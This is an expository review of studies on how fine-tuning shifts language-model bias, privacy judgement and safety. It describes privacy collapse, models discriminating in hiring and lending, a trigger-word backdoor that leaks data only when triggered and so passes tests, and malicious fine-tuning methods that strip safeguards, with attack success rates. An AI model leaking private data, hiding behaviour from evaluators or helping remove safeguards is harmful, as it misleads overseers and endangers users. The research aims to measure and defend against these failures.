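A gap between explicit and implicit bias can also appear without alignment. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison of base models, larger models scored lower on explicit bias and higher on implicit bias. The largest, with 405 billion parameters, scored 0.03 on explicit bias and about 0.72 on implicit bias.

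### How much SFT contributes

Neither comparison isolates the effect of SFT. Meta used both SFT and preference learning to align Llama 3, and Zhao and colleagues applied DPO directly to base models. Separating the effects of the two methods requires a model saved after each stage of training, which the Olmo family provides.

*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 780 saved versions of several models, including Olmo 2 after SFT, DPO and RL. It checked whether each version gave a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence, such as one calling Italians "lazy", than to the same sentence with "diligent" instead. In the smallest Olmo 2, the preference for stereotypes rose most sharply in the first 7% of pretraining, then stayed roughly stable through every later stage, with small shifts for some types of bias.

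This test compares the probabilities of complete sentences, so a model does not have to follow instructions. If alignment greatly strengthened stereotyped associations in general, the scores should have risen after SFT or DPO. They stayed stable, which fits the idea that Sun and colleagues' aligned model showed more implicit bias partly because it was better at the word task, although the models and stereotypes differed.

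SFT did change other behaviour. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) examined stories Olmo 3 wrote about workers whose gender the prompt didn't specify. The odds that the worker was a woman were 2.31 times the base model's after SFT, 2.77 times after DPO and 3.14 times after RL, so most of the shift happened during SFT. If 40% of the workers in the base model's stories had been women, these ratios would correspond to about 61%, 65% and 68%.

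In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) asked ten models to choose between two applicants for a job, and varied the race, gender and age that one applicant's name and graduation date suggested. The fully trained models were 3.6% less likely than their base versions to call back older applicants, and the shift appeared in eight of the ten.

Comparing saved versions of Olmo 3 showed that the increase in age bias came from the SFT stage. That stage also most improved the model's ability to choose applicants by their skills, degrees and job history. SFT can therefore introduce a bias while making the model better at the task. Each stage used different data, so the cause may be the examples rather than the SFT loss.

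### From word associations to decisions

These tests matter mainly if they predict a model's decisions about people. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the word test that Apsel and Jones used, and found that GPT-4's scores on it were linked to its decisions. In one task, the model writes profiles of a woman named Julia and a man named Ben, then decides who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. Each one-point increase in the word-association score was associated with 2.68 times the odds of a discriminatory decision.

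Bai and colleagues calculated this by having GPT-4 do the word test and the decision in the same prompt, so its word pairings could have influenced the decision. GPT-4 was also less biased when it considered one person at a time. For example, it answered yes 91% of the time when asked whether female students should study science. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that researchers dispute how well implicit tests predict behaviour in both people and models.

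Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Language Models*, ran three standard tests of gender and occupation bias on seven models, then looked for similar bias in bedtime stories, user profiles and English exercises that the models wrote. The test results did not correspond to the bias in these longer texts. Seven models are too few to rule out a modest relationship, but a developer could not have used the standard tests to choose the least biased model.

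Direct questions can also understate a model's bias. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2025), GPT-4o made choices for simulated people with different social characteristics. The average difference between groups was 0.549, compared with 0.083 when the researchers asked the model about the groups directly. The simulation measures how the model portrays members of each group, which may differ from how it would treat applicants from those groups.

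### Hiring and lending

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) found that recent models did not favour White applicants, which suggests that implicit word associations did not carry over to hiring. The study gave 14 models pairs of applications that differed only in whether the name was typical of Black or White Americans. GPT-3.5, from 2023, called back White applicants 2.12 percentage points more often. Every model from 2024 or later showed either no significant gap or a gap in favour of Black applicants, the largest being 3.01 points in Llama 3.1 8B.

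Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in alignment caused the reversal, but they tested no base models and only one model from 2023. They also had the models assess one applicant at a time, the format in which Bai and colleagues found less bias.

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found larger gaps in the same direction. With short, simple prompts and an instruction to avoid bias, the models treated applicants almost equally. After the researchers added details such as a description of the company's culture, interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female candidates. The models' written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

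Their remedy was the opposite of Sun and colleagues'. They located a direction u in the model's activations that separates Black from White applicants, and changed each activation v to

v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

where b is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along u. If White applicants average 3 on this scale and Black applicants average −1, the edit moves every applicant to 1. Together with a similar edit for gender, this kept the gaps below 2.5%.

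Adding racial information helped in the word test and removing it helped in hiring, but the two results are compatible. Names and colleges already indicate an applicant's likely race, which the model should not use to choose whom to interview. In the word test, the model may need to recognise the racial meaning before it can avoid the stereotype.

Bias against minorities persists in lending. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson et al., 2026) tested four models on 8,373 real mortgage applications from neighbourhoods with large minority populations, and on a second version of each application set in a mostly White neighbourhood with a similar relative income. Three of the four models denied the original version more often. For Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, Llama 3.1 8B denied 54.7% of the original applications and 34.0% of the versions set in mostly White neighbourhoods.

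This is the same model that favoured Black names most strongly in Gao and colleagues' hiring test. The lending prompts gave the neighbourhood's percentage of minority residents instead of a name and left out credit scores and savings, so the model may have relied on the neighbourhood more than it would with a full application. Even so, a single score for implicit racial bias could not have predicted both results.

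The fourth model, Mistral 7B, had almost no gap in denials but often gave different reasons for denying the two versions of an application. For Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, it cited the vague reason "Other" in 51.3% of denials of the original applications and 7.7% of denials of the White versions. Instructions to avoid bias had mixed effects. Telling Llama to ignore the neighbourhood cut its average gap from 12.0 to 5.6 points, while telling it to act as a fair-lending examiner raised the gap to 14.1. The researchers did not use the models' own chat templates, which could have affected how closely the models followed these instructions.

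### Fine-tuning for fairer decisions

Training a model for a profession does not necessarily make its decisions fair. Agarwal and colleagues tested a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned for finance. Its average gap was 8.8 points, somewhat smaller than the general model's. But in denials for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, it cited insufficient cash 35.3% of the time, against 18.0% for the White versions, although the prompts did not mention savings.

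Few studies have fine-tuned models specifically for fairness in hiring or lending. *Foundation Models at Work* (2025) trained GPT-2 to rewrite job descriptions to suit a more diverse group of candidates. The training combined SFT on job descriptions with a further step that optimised for diversity. This method scored better on diversity than other methods, but they all scored similarly on a second measure, which compares outcomes between groups. The model only rewrote job descriptions, so the study does not show whether SFT can make a model choose fairly among applicants.

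*Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) compared SFT and DPO on Llama 3 8B, but on general stereotypes rather than decisions. SFT on equal numbers of stereotyped and anti-stereotyped texts had a weaker effect than DPO. DPO could remove the preference for stereotypes, but it reversed the bias unless the researchers chose the settings carefully.

Reversal is a practical risk in hiring, where many recent models already favour Black and female candidates. Training such a model to favour them more would increase the unfairness. Safer SFT data would pair applications that differ only in the applicant's group and give both the same decision and reasons. These examples would teach equal treatment without assuming which group the model currently favours.

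## Harmless fine-tuning data that weakened privacy judgement

Developers who adapt a chat model to office work or customer support often screen the training data for harmful content. Goel and colleagues found that data can pass such a screen and still damage contextual privacy, an effect they call privacy collapse. When they fine-tuned six models on the answers of an eager office assistant, the models' accuracy on PrivacyLens fell by an average of 70.2% relative to its starting level. Copies trained on a more cautious assistant's answers to the same requests lost far less accuracy.

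The comparison is good evidence that the behaviour in the examples caused most of the decline in the models' privacy judgement. It is less clear how harmless those examples were, or how often the models would leak information in real use.

### Two answers to each request

The training data consisted of 3,000 requests to an office assistant, such as scheduling a meeting or finding a document. GPT-4o-mini wrote two answers to each, one in which the assistant uses any information it can reach and one in which it asks before looking beyond the request. For example, when a user wants a reminder about their last appointment, both assistants give the doctor's name, the date and the time. The cautious one then asks whether the user needs anything else, while the eager one mentions the user's back pain and offers some articles about it.

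Goel and colleagues trained one copy of each of six models on the eager answers and another on the cautious ones, and repeated each run three times with different random seeds. Five were OpenAI models, which customers can fine-tune through the company's service. The sixth was Llama 3 8B, whose weights are public.

This design separates the effect of fine-tuning from the effect of the norm in the examples. Both copies were trained on the same requests and the same number of answers, which were similar in length and came from the same writer. If fine-tuning alone weakened privacy, it should have done so equally in both copies. Any difference between them should come from how the assistant in the examples treats information that nobody has told it to use.

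### Results on two privacy tests

In each of PrivacyLens's 493 scenarios, the model sees what an AI agent has done so far and must decide whether a piece of information belongs in the agent's next message. In one scenario, a bank manager wants to send his son savings tips for a school project, and the agent finds a customer's balance of more than $500,000 in the manager's notes.

The table shows the share of scenarios in which each model made the right decision, with the relative change in brackets.

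| Model | Before | After eager answers | After cautious answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 91.1% | 5.6% (−94%) | 91.1% (0%) |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 95.5% | 50.5% (−47%) | 82.0% (−14%) |
| GPT-4o | 95.3% | 11.9% (−88%) | 79.3% (−17%) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.2% | 1.6% (−98%) | 82.6% (−2%) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.5% | 39.6% (−39%) | 65.8% (+2%) |
| Llama 3 8B | 72.4% | 24.6% (−66%) | 62.0% (−14%) |

In Goel and colleagues' own figures, three of the six cautious copies lost between 14% and 17% (10 to 16 percentage points), although they write that the cautious copies lost less than 1.5%. The choice of scenarios can't explain losses that large, so fine-tuning itself probably did some harm in those models. The main result still holds, because the eager copy scored 26 to 85 points below the cautious copy in every model.

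The cautious answers taught the models to ask permission, which may also have hidden some of the harm from fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on a third set of answers that neither used extra information nor asked about it would show how much harm was hidden.

The other test, CIMemories, gives a model a store of about 100 facts about an invented user and asks it to write a message, such as a loan application. The model should include the facts the task requires and leave out the rest. After training on the eager answers, accuracy on 100 of these scenarios fell by about 15% on average. In one scenario, a user wants to ask a team leader for a different project. The original GPT-4.1 cited changes in the user's schedule. The fine-tuned version mentioned the user's performance in a wound-care certification and "the licensing situation", which alluded to a suspended licence.

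In most of its leaks on CIMemories (74.2%), GPT-4.1 revealed stored details that the task did not need, usually a home address. In the rest, it gave a suitable recipient too much medical or legal information.

The drop may be smaller partly because models already do badly on CIMemories. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) cites violation rates of up to 69% for leading models. The test format may also matter, because CIMemories has the model write a message, while Goel and colleagues used PrivacyLens as a multiple-choice test.

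### The wording of the test and the training data

In the PrivacyLens prompt that Goel and colleagues print, the model must choose "(A) Yes" or "(B) No" when asked whether it is acceptable to include the information. Guessing would score about 50%, although they describe the lowest scores as near random. The right decision is to withhold the information, so GPT-4o-mini's score of 1.6% means that it answered yes almost every time.

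A model that had learned to agree with everything, or to pick the first option, would get the same score. The eager assistant never checks whether it is allowed to do something, so training on its answers could well teach a model to say yes in general. Swapping the two options and adding scenarios where sharing is right would distinguish these habits from a loss of privacy judgement.

Answers to such a question may also be a poor guide to what a model does. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) had models carry out the final action in PrivacyLens and checked whether it leaked anything. The lowest leak rate in its comparison was 38.3%, for both GPT-5.4-mini and a small model trained for contextual privacy. The original models' scores of over 90% in the table therefore don't imply that they would have leaked in fewer than 10% of real tasks. *PrivacyLens* (2024), which introduced the benchmark, also cautions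 that GPT-4 produced all the steps before the final action, which another model might not have taken, and that the scenarios reflect privacy norms in the United States.

The eager answers were also less harmless than they sound. Goel and colleagues say that the answers contain no explicit privacy violations, because a personal assistant may use its user's information. But GPT-4o-mini wrote them in response to a prompt for a "boundary-crossing" answer that presents the intrusion as personalisation or efficiency, with a note on which norm it violated. The example in the prompt is an assistant that, without asking, uses a file the user had sent to someone else the day before. A filter for harmful content would probably pass such answers. Still, the largest losses came from data written to break a privacy norm subtly, so the evidence that truly harmless data weakens privacy judgement comes from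 other datasets.

### Dialogue, customer support and code

Goel and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini on existing public datasets, using 3,000 examples from each of the dialogue, customer-support and maths sets. The table gives the relative change in PrivacyLens accuracy.

| Training data | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Empathetic conversations | −24.3% | −20.4% |
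| The same, with users' demographic details | −33.3% | −22.1% |
| The same, with demographic and financial details | −28.5% | −24.2% |
| Customer support on Twitter | −17.1% | −18.9% |
| Code with added debugging output | −20.2% | −18.8% |

GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 84% to about 64%, a relative drop of 24.3%. These losses are much smaller than those from the eager answers, but developers really do train on this kind of data. Fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, reduced accuracy by only 1.7%, further evidence that fine-tuning need not harm privacy much.

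Goel and colleagues think that the datasets that weakened privacy judgement all present available information as free to use. The empathetic conversations encourage attention to personal feelings. The debugging code prints the value of every variable, and a model might learn from this to disclose information about people too. That explanation is hard to assess because they report no run on the same code without the debugging output, and ordinary code might have had a similar effect.

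The conversations also differ from a chat model's usual style. In one, a user feels let down after overeating, and the assistant replies that diets "always suck" and calls the user "bro". Training a model to write like this could disrupt many of its behaviours at once. People also wrote the GSM8K solutions, so human authorship alone cannot explain the losses. But the careful arithmetic in those solutions is probably closer to what these models already produce.

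Adding personal details to the conversations increased the loss in both models, even though the assistant never misused those details. Adding financial information to the demographic details had mixed effects, reducing the loss in one model and increasing it in the other.

### Safety scores that hid the loss

The models trained on empathetic conversations and customer support looked healthy on other tests. Their scores on AgentHarm, a set of malicious tasks for AI agents, changed by at most 2%, and their scores on CommonSenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, held steady or improved. A developer who ran only these tests would have noticed nothing. Goel and colleagues build this into their definition, under which privacy collapse occurs when

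average rise in the probability of a leak > τ, and |change in general performance| ≤ ε

where τ is a chosen threshold and ε is a small constant.

They do not report these tests for the models trained on the eager answers, whose privacy scores had fallen the most. It is therefore unknown whether other scores also hold up when the PrivacyLens score drops by 98%.

OpenAI's precautions may have helped keep the safety scores stable. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on general instructions through the same service and found that it complied with fewer unsafe requests than before. The service's log recorded a check of the new model against OpenAI's usage policies, and the researchers infer that the company adds safety measures during or after fine-tuning. If those measures cover malicious requests but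 not contextual privacy, they would produce the pattern that Goel and colleagues found.

In open models without such protection, fine-tuning on harmless data can quickly remove safeguards. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two models on 100 random examples from the Alpaca dataset. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 6.2% of the harmful requests in a standard test before fine-tuning and 75.4% afterwards. For Qwen2.5 7B, the rate rose from 7.3% to 63.6%.

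The training took only 25 updates, but Llama's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 68.6% to 55.0%, which suggests that the training damaged more than the model's safeguards. With LoRA, training on the same 100 examples left the MMLU score almost unchanged, and the model complied with only 2.4% of harmful requests. That rate rose to 44.8% when LoRA training used 5,000 examples.

Guo and colleagues also tested whether conflicting gradients caused the damage. They ranked the Alpaca examples by how closely their gradients resembled those of harmful examples, and trained Llama on the 100 that resembled them least. The model still complied with 52.7% of harmful requests, compared with 76.2% after training on random examples. Conflict therefore made the damage worse but was not necessary for it. The same could be true of the fall in fairness that Qian and colleagues attributed to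 a conflict with privacy.

Customer-support data has damaged safeguards as well. Choudhari and Singh, in *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning*, trained open chat models of up to 8 billion parameters on 5,000 real message pairs from a booking service. The average share of unsafe requests that the models firmly refused fell from 42.6% to single digits. The damage was greatest in models trained on messages that still contained customers' personal information, and these models sometimes gave out identifying details in reply to philosophical questions. A routine safety test would have caught this failure, but not the one in Goel and colleagues' customer-support models.

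Such data is hard to screen because, as *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out, the samples contain nothing for a toxicity detector to find. Testing the finished model can also miss the problem. Goel and colleagues trained models to act as the eager assistant only when a trigger word appeared in the prompt. The models did well on PrivacyLens without the trigger but leaked more private information when it was present.

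### Inside one small model

To find out where the change occurred, Goel and colleagues compared Llama 3 8B before and after training on the eager answers, using 50 PrivacyLens scenarios. They first used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the activations at an earlier layer to show which answer the model would give if it stopped there. In the original model, most layers did not clearly favour either answer, but there was a strong shift towards withholding the information near the end. The fine-tuned model lacked this late shift, and its last layers favoured disclosure.

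They then calculated a privacy direction at each layer:

v = average activation for safe answers − average activation for leaky answers

The cosine similarity between a direction before and after training measures how much training changed it. It is 1 if the two are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The direction for everyday reasoning, built in the same way, stayed nearly the same at every layer. The privacy direction changed sharply from about layer 25 onwards, and its similarity was −0.75 in the last layer.

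Goel and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning overwrote the model's privacy norms in its late layers. Their evidence comes from one small model trained for ten epochs, while the OpenAI models were trained for one. The last layers are also closest to the output, so they must differ in a model that has switched its answer from no to yes. The reversal in those layers is therefore partly the same finding as the change in behaviour.

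A single direction may also be too simple a measure. *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* tested how well a model's activations separate appropriate from inappropriate disclosures, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. One direction scored 0.43, and three together scored 0.77. The paper found separate directions for the type of information, the recipient and the terms of sharing. It also found that models can break norms they represent accurately. Llama 3.1 8B disclosed private information in 42.5% of role-play scenarios, although a simple classifier could identify the correct norm from its activations.

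Goel and colleagues' fine-tuned models may likewise still recognise when a disclosure is inappropriate but no longer act on that judgement. There is some evidence that this happens with refusals. Guo and colleagues applied the logit lens to a Llama model that had lost its safeguards and found that the signal for refusing still grew from layer to layer, but the signal for complying grew more. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar separation between recognising harm and refusing.

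When Guo and colleagues replaced the last layer's activation with the one from before fine-tuning, they restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusal. A figure near 100% was to be expected, because the last layer's output almost completely determines the next word, yet they treat it as proof that this layer controls the change. The ease of repair is more informative, because ten safety examples brought the rate of harmful compliance back to 0% after training on 100 Alpaca examples. That would be surprising if the model had to learn from scratch what counts as harmful. Guo and colleagues did not check whether the repaired models also refused harmless requests.

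### Good advice in the wrong setting

Goel and colleagues presented their work at a computational linguistics conference in July 2026, and no exact replication seems to have appeared. The closest independent test is *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* by Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026). They fine-tuned four open models on 1,000 examples in which sharing or keeping data is good advice, such as preserving research data so that others can check the results. They then asked the models about cases where the same advice would be bad, such as keeping the personal data of a mobile app's users. Another set of examples covered choosing animals by sex for breeding, and the test questions for that set were about how men and women should be treated.

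The table shows the percentage of answers that a judge model considered clearly misaligned.

| Model | Privacy, before | Privacy, after | Gender, before | Gender, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 1.0 | 11.9 | 0.6 | 34.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.2 | 15.3 | 1.6 | 29.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.4 | 31.2 | 3.0 | 43.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2.2 | 28.2 | 3.4 | 51.1 |

These examples are a better test of harmless data than the eager office assistant, because Bakman and colleagues removed any that the judge found misaligned. The damage was narrow, since training on the data-sharing examples had little effect on answers about gender and barely changed scores on three general tests. But those tests did not include plainly harmful requests, so they do not show whether the models' safeguards still worked.

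The researchers deliberately made the test questions resemble the training questions. Rewording the test questions reduced the misaligned answers but left the rates well above their starting levels. Existing data had a similar effect. Bakman and colleagues picked 391 examples from the public instruction set Dolly in which the model is right to prefer one option, such as a vehicle that cannot get a flat tyre. When asked questions such as which kind of job applicant to avoid, models trained on these examples gave more unfair answers than models trained on 391 random Dolly examples.

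Bakman and colleagues attribute this to similarities in how a model represents the questions. If two questions have similar activations, an update that changes the answer to one tends to change the answer to the other. To test this, they made the activations for the two kinds of question less similar during training, and misaligned answers became much rarer in most cases. The models also learned the training examples less thoroughly, which may account for part of the improvement.

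They suggest that privacy collapse may be a special case of the same confusion. This explanation fits the office assistant, whose use of emails and files resembles the situations in PrivacyLens. It fits the debugging code less well, because a program that logs its variables has little in common with a question about a customer's bank balance.

Fine-tuning does not always increase leaks. In *Decomposed Trust* (2025), training Llama 2 on ordinary tasks had mixed effects on whether it repeated personal information from earlier in a conversation. *Sleeping Secrets* (2026) examines the separate risk that fine-tuning can make private facts from a model's earlier training accessible again.

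### Variation between runs

Safety scores after fine-tuning can vary a lot by chance. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Dolly and Alpaca, using five random seeds for each model and dataset pair, and tested every version on the unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench. In the most extreme case, Llama complied with 73% of the requests under one seed and 82% under another, after the same amount of training on the same data.

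Results from the same fine-tuned model varied when the researchers repeated the test, generally more than the original model's did. At the higher of two temperatures, Llama complied more often on average, while Mistral showed no clear difference. One fine-tuned Llama responded to a request for an insult aimed at Asian students with a reprimand, then gave a racist answer to the same prompt on a later run.

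Fraser and colleagues also trained Llama on its own answers to the Dolly and Alpaca questions. This did much less harm than training on the original answers, and they conclude that new content causes most of the loss. However, they describe both open models as instruction-tuned but link to versions that have had only pretraining. If they used those versions, the models had few safeguards to lose, and part of the rise in compliance would come from learning to follow instructions at all, though the variation between runs would still be real.

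A spread of nine points cannot explain the gap of at least 26 points that Goel and colleagues found between the eager and cautious copies of every model. It could explain smaller differences, such as the effect of financial details in the empathetic conversations. This comparison is rough because the two teams used different models and tests.

### Remedies

Goel and colleagues first tried removing the worst training examples. They scored each example by the product of its activation h and the privacy direction v:

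score = h · v

A strongly negative score means the example pushes the model away from protecting privacy. One of the lowest scores, −4.4, went to a conversation in which a user describes feeling claustrophobic on a train and the assistant claims to feel the same way. A technical exchange about icons on a watch scored −0.7.

Dropping the lowest-scoring 10% of the empathetic conversations reduced GPT-4o-mini's loss on PrivacyLens from 24.3% to 14.9%, and GPT-4.1-mini's from 20.4% to 11.1%. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose by about eight points, which is close to the spread between seeds that Fraser and colleagues saw, but both models improved by a similar amount, so chance is a less likely explanation. Outsiders cannot read the activations of OpenAI's models, so the scores presumably came from Llama. If so, examples that are bad for one model may also be bad for others. Goel and colleagues did not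 try removing a random 10%, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the scoring.

They also replaced some of the eager answers with cautious ones. GPT-4o-mini lost 98.1% of its original accuracy when trained only on eager answers, 92.6% when a tenth were cautious, 82.0% when a quarter were and 65.0% when half were. Even after training on the last mixture, it was right in only about 29% of scenarios, down from 84% before training. Both kinds of answer respond to the same sort of request, so the mixture cannot teach a model when it needs to ask.

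Bakman and colleagues brought misaligned privacy answers back to about their original rate by adding 50 good answers about sensitive data to the 1,000 training examples. Adding general safety data did not reliably help, whether they used up to 4,000 examples from one public collection or the 2,483 that Bianchi and colleagues had released. However, the 50 answers came from the same pool as the test questions, and a developer would have to know in advance which situations were at risk.

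Bakman and colleagues almost eliminated the privacy problem in the fine-tuned models by putting a few good answers about sensitive data in the prompt before each question. Bad examples in the prompt seem to do less harm than the same kind of examples in training. Goel and colleagues put between 32 and 256 demonstrations of eager assistance into the prompts of models they had not fine-tuned, and found no significant loss of privacy. They did not test DPO or RL, so it is unknown whether rewarding the same eager behaviour would damage privacy as much as training models to imitate it.

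## Malicious fine-tuning and attempts to repair the model

SFT raises the probability of whatever answers are in the training data, so both developers and attackers can use it. For the question "Are women worse drivers than men?", a developer would train the model to answer "I doubt it", but someone who wanted a sexist chatbot could use the same loss and software to train it to answer "I think so". Malicious fine-tuning is SFT intended to remove a model's safeguards. Anyone can attempt it on a model with public weights, and customers can attempt it on some closed models through the companies' fine-tuning services.

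*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) showed that fine-tuning on as few as ten harmful examples could disrupt the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 Chat. The models also complied with kinds of requests that the examples had not covered. According to Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a summary by the same researchers, this suggests that the training mostly uncovered behaviour the models already had. Later studies compared training methods, tried to repair the damage, and looked for protections developers could build in before release.

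### Which methods removed safeguards

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, attacked four chat models with 7 to 9 billion weights and then tried to repair two of them. They compared two preference methods, DPO and ORPO, with four cheap forms of SFT:

- LoRA
- QLoRA, which applies LoRA to a compressed copy of the model
- AdaLoRA, which gives more of the trainable numbers to the matrices that matter most
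- IA3, which trains only a few vectors that rescale the model's activations

The attack data covered 13 kinds of misuse, including hate speech and privacy violations. Each question came with a harmful answer and a refusal. SFT trained the models to imitate the harmful answer, while the preference methods trained them to prefer it to the refusal.

The researchers then asked 1,900 other unsafe questions and had three judge models vote on each answer. On a sample of 200 answers, the vote matched human labels 84% of the time. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers, including for full fine-tuning, which the researchers added as a comparison.

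| Model | Before | LoRA | QLoRA | AdaLoRA | IA3 | Full SFT | DPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 35 | 74 | 68 | 76 | 52 | 74 | 41 | 76 |
| Mistral | 53 | 78 | 76 | 73 | 56 | 79 | 60 | 77 |
| GLM-4 | 25 | 75 | 64 | 49 | 34 | 80 | 43 | 69 |
| Gemma 2 | 2 | 9 | 11 | 2 | 2 | 51 | 23 | 80 |
| Average | 29 | 59 | 55 | 50 | 36 | 71 | 42 | 75 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that ORPO is the most effective attack, but its lead comes entirely from Gemma 2. The other three models averaged 74% after ORPO, 76% after LoRA and 78% after full fine-tuning. They also describe Gemma 2 as resistant to SFT, but full fine-tuning raised its rate from 2% to 51%, so the resistance seems to apply only to methods that train few parameters.

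The attacks did little harm to the models' usefulness. The average score on four tests of knowledge, maths, reading and common sense was 74.7 before the attacks, 73.6 after ORPO and 68.5 after LoRA. Part of the drop after LoRA came from Llama answering in the wrong format.

### Why ORPO and DPO behaved differently

DPO was a much weaker attack than ORPO, although both are preference methods and the researchers ran them at the same learning rate. The likely reason is in the loss. For a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, the ORPO loss is

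L = L_SFT(y⁺) − λ log σ( log [odds(y⁺|x) / odds(y⁻|x)] )

where odds(y|x) = P(y|x) / (1 − P(y|x)), and λ sets the weight of the comparison. The first term is the ordinary SFT loss on the preferred answer, so ORPO is partly SFT. DPO has only a comparison.

In the earlier example, the DPO loss was the same whether the preferred and rejected answers ended with probabilities of 0.50 and 0.05 or 0.20 and 0.02. ORPO's first term is 0.69 in the first case and 1.61 in the second, so ORPO favours making the preferred answer likely. In an attack, training with DPO can lower the loss by making refusals rare without making harmful answers common.

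Zhang and colleagues offer the same explanation and support it with the logit lens, the layer-by-layer test that Goel and colleagues used. Given a violent request, both the original Gemma 2 and the LoRA version produced words of apology in their late layers. The DPO version produced words of hesitation instead, and the ORPO version produced words about violence. This test used only one prompt, but the result fits the scores. For removing safeguards, then, it is useful to distinguish methods that train a model to imitate an answer from those that only compare two answers.

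### Repairing the models

To restore safeguards, Zhang and colleagues trained each of the six attacked copies of Llama 3.1 and the six of Gemma 2 with all six methods. The main repair data was 950 examples from safe-rlhf, a public set of questions, each with a safer and a less safe answer. SFT trained the model to imitate the safer answer, and the preference methods trained it to prefer that answer.

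The paper reports the change in the rate of unsafe answers for every combination. The table adds those changes to the rates after each attack to give approximate final rates for three of the repair methods on Llama 3.1. The original model's rate was 35%.

| Attack on Llama 3.1 | Before repair | After LoRA repair | After ORPO repair | After DPO repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 74 | 43 | 42 | 74 |
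| QLoRA | 68 | 42 | 40 | 70 |
| AdaLoRA | 76 | 41 | 41 | 0 |
| IA3 | 52 | 43 | 37 | 0 |
| DPO | 41 | 46 | 39 | 4 |
| ORPO | 76 | 42 | 38 | 0 |

DPO was the most effective method for repairing models, although it was the weaker of the two preference methods for attacking them. Zhang and colleagues emphasise this asymmetry. But DPO's repairs either worked almost completely or failed. It did nothing for the copies attacked with LoRA and QLoRA, although it repaired those attacked with AdaLoRA and ORPO, which had been slightly less safe. The researchers do not explain these failures, which matter in practice because a company that downloads a model from a stranger will rarely know how someone attacked it.

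LoRA and ORPO were more predictable, bringing every copy to between 37% and 46% whatever its rate before repair. As a result, they made the copy attacked with DPO less safe in one case and barely safer in the other. The pattern is even clearer in Gemma 2, where ORPO repair left all six copies between 41% and 44%. Two of those copies had a rate of only 2% after the attack, so the repair did far more damage than the attack.

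Zhang and colleagues suggest that imitation overfits to the surface wording of the repair data. Another cause, judging by the final rates, is that the models were approaching the safety of the answers they imitated. The researchers note that datasets like this guarantee only that the preferred answer is less harmful than the rejected one, and it may still be bad. DPO learns from the difference between the two answers, so it can make a model safer than either. Weak example answers may also explain why Qian and colleagues' models became less fair.

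The success of repair also depended heavily on the data. After LoRA repair with hh-rlhf, a second public dataset, between 49% and 62% of Llama's answers were unsafe. For the copy attacked with ORPO, DPO lowered the unsafe rate by only 11 points with hh-rlhf, compared with 76 points with safe-rlhf.

### The cost of repair

On safe-rlhf, DPO repair lowered Llama's average usefulness score by 7.9 points, compared with 5.5 for ORPO and 2.5 for LoRA. AdaLoRA and IA3 barely lowered it. The worst trade-off came from using DPO on the copy attacked with LoRA, which lost 11.9 points and became no safer. Gemma 2 lost only about one point on average with DPO.

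These scores probably also miss over-refusal, because Zhang and colleagues did not test harmless requests. DPO's best results could include a good deal of it. A rate near zero is far below the original Llama's 35%, and the test includes 255 questions about legal, financial and health matters, some of which a useful assistant would answer with care.

Repair also did not simply undo an attack. Over five rounds of attack and repair with ORPO, Llama became modestly less useful, later attacks removed less of its safety, and later repairs restored less of it. The same happened when the repair data was the attack's own answer pairs with the preferences reversed, although those pairs gave the best repair.

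### A defence that makes the model collapse

A developer who publishes a model's weights cannot repair other people's copies, so any protection has to be built into the weights before release. *SDD* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) proposes Self-Degraded Defense, which is designed to make an attacked model useless rather than keep it safe.

Chen and colleagues used ordinary SFT on data that paired harmful requests with good answers to unrelated questions. For example, they paired a request for help in bullying a child with a short biography of J.K. Rowling. A program compared the meaning of each request and answer and replaced any answer that was too closely related. After training, the model responds to harmful requests with fluent but irrelevant text.

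An attacker trains the model to give harmful answers instead of its current ones. This makes an ordinary chat model less likely to refuse, but it makes a model with SDD less likely to give well-written, informative answers, so Chen and colleagues expect that model's general ability to fall.

That last step is the weak point of the argument. The attack lowers the probability of good answers to harmful requests, but the SFT loss does not require the model to stop giving good answers to other questions. Experiments are needed to show whether the damage spreads to those answers.

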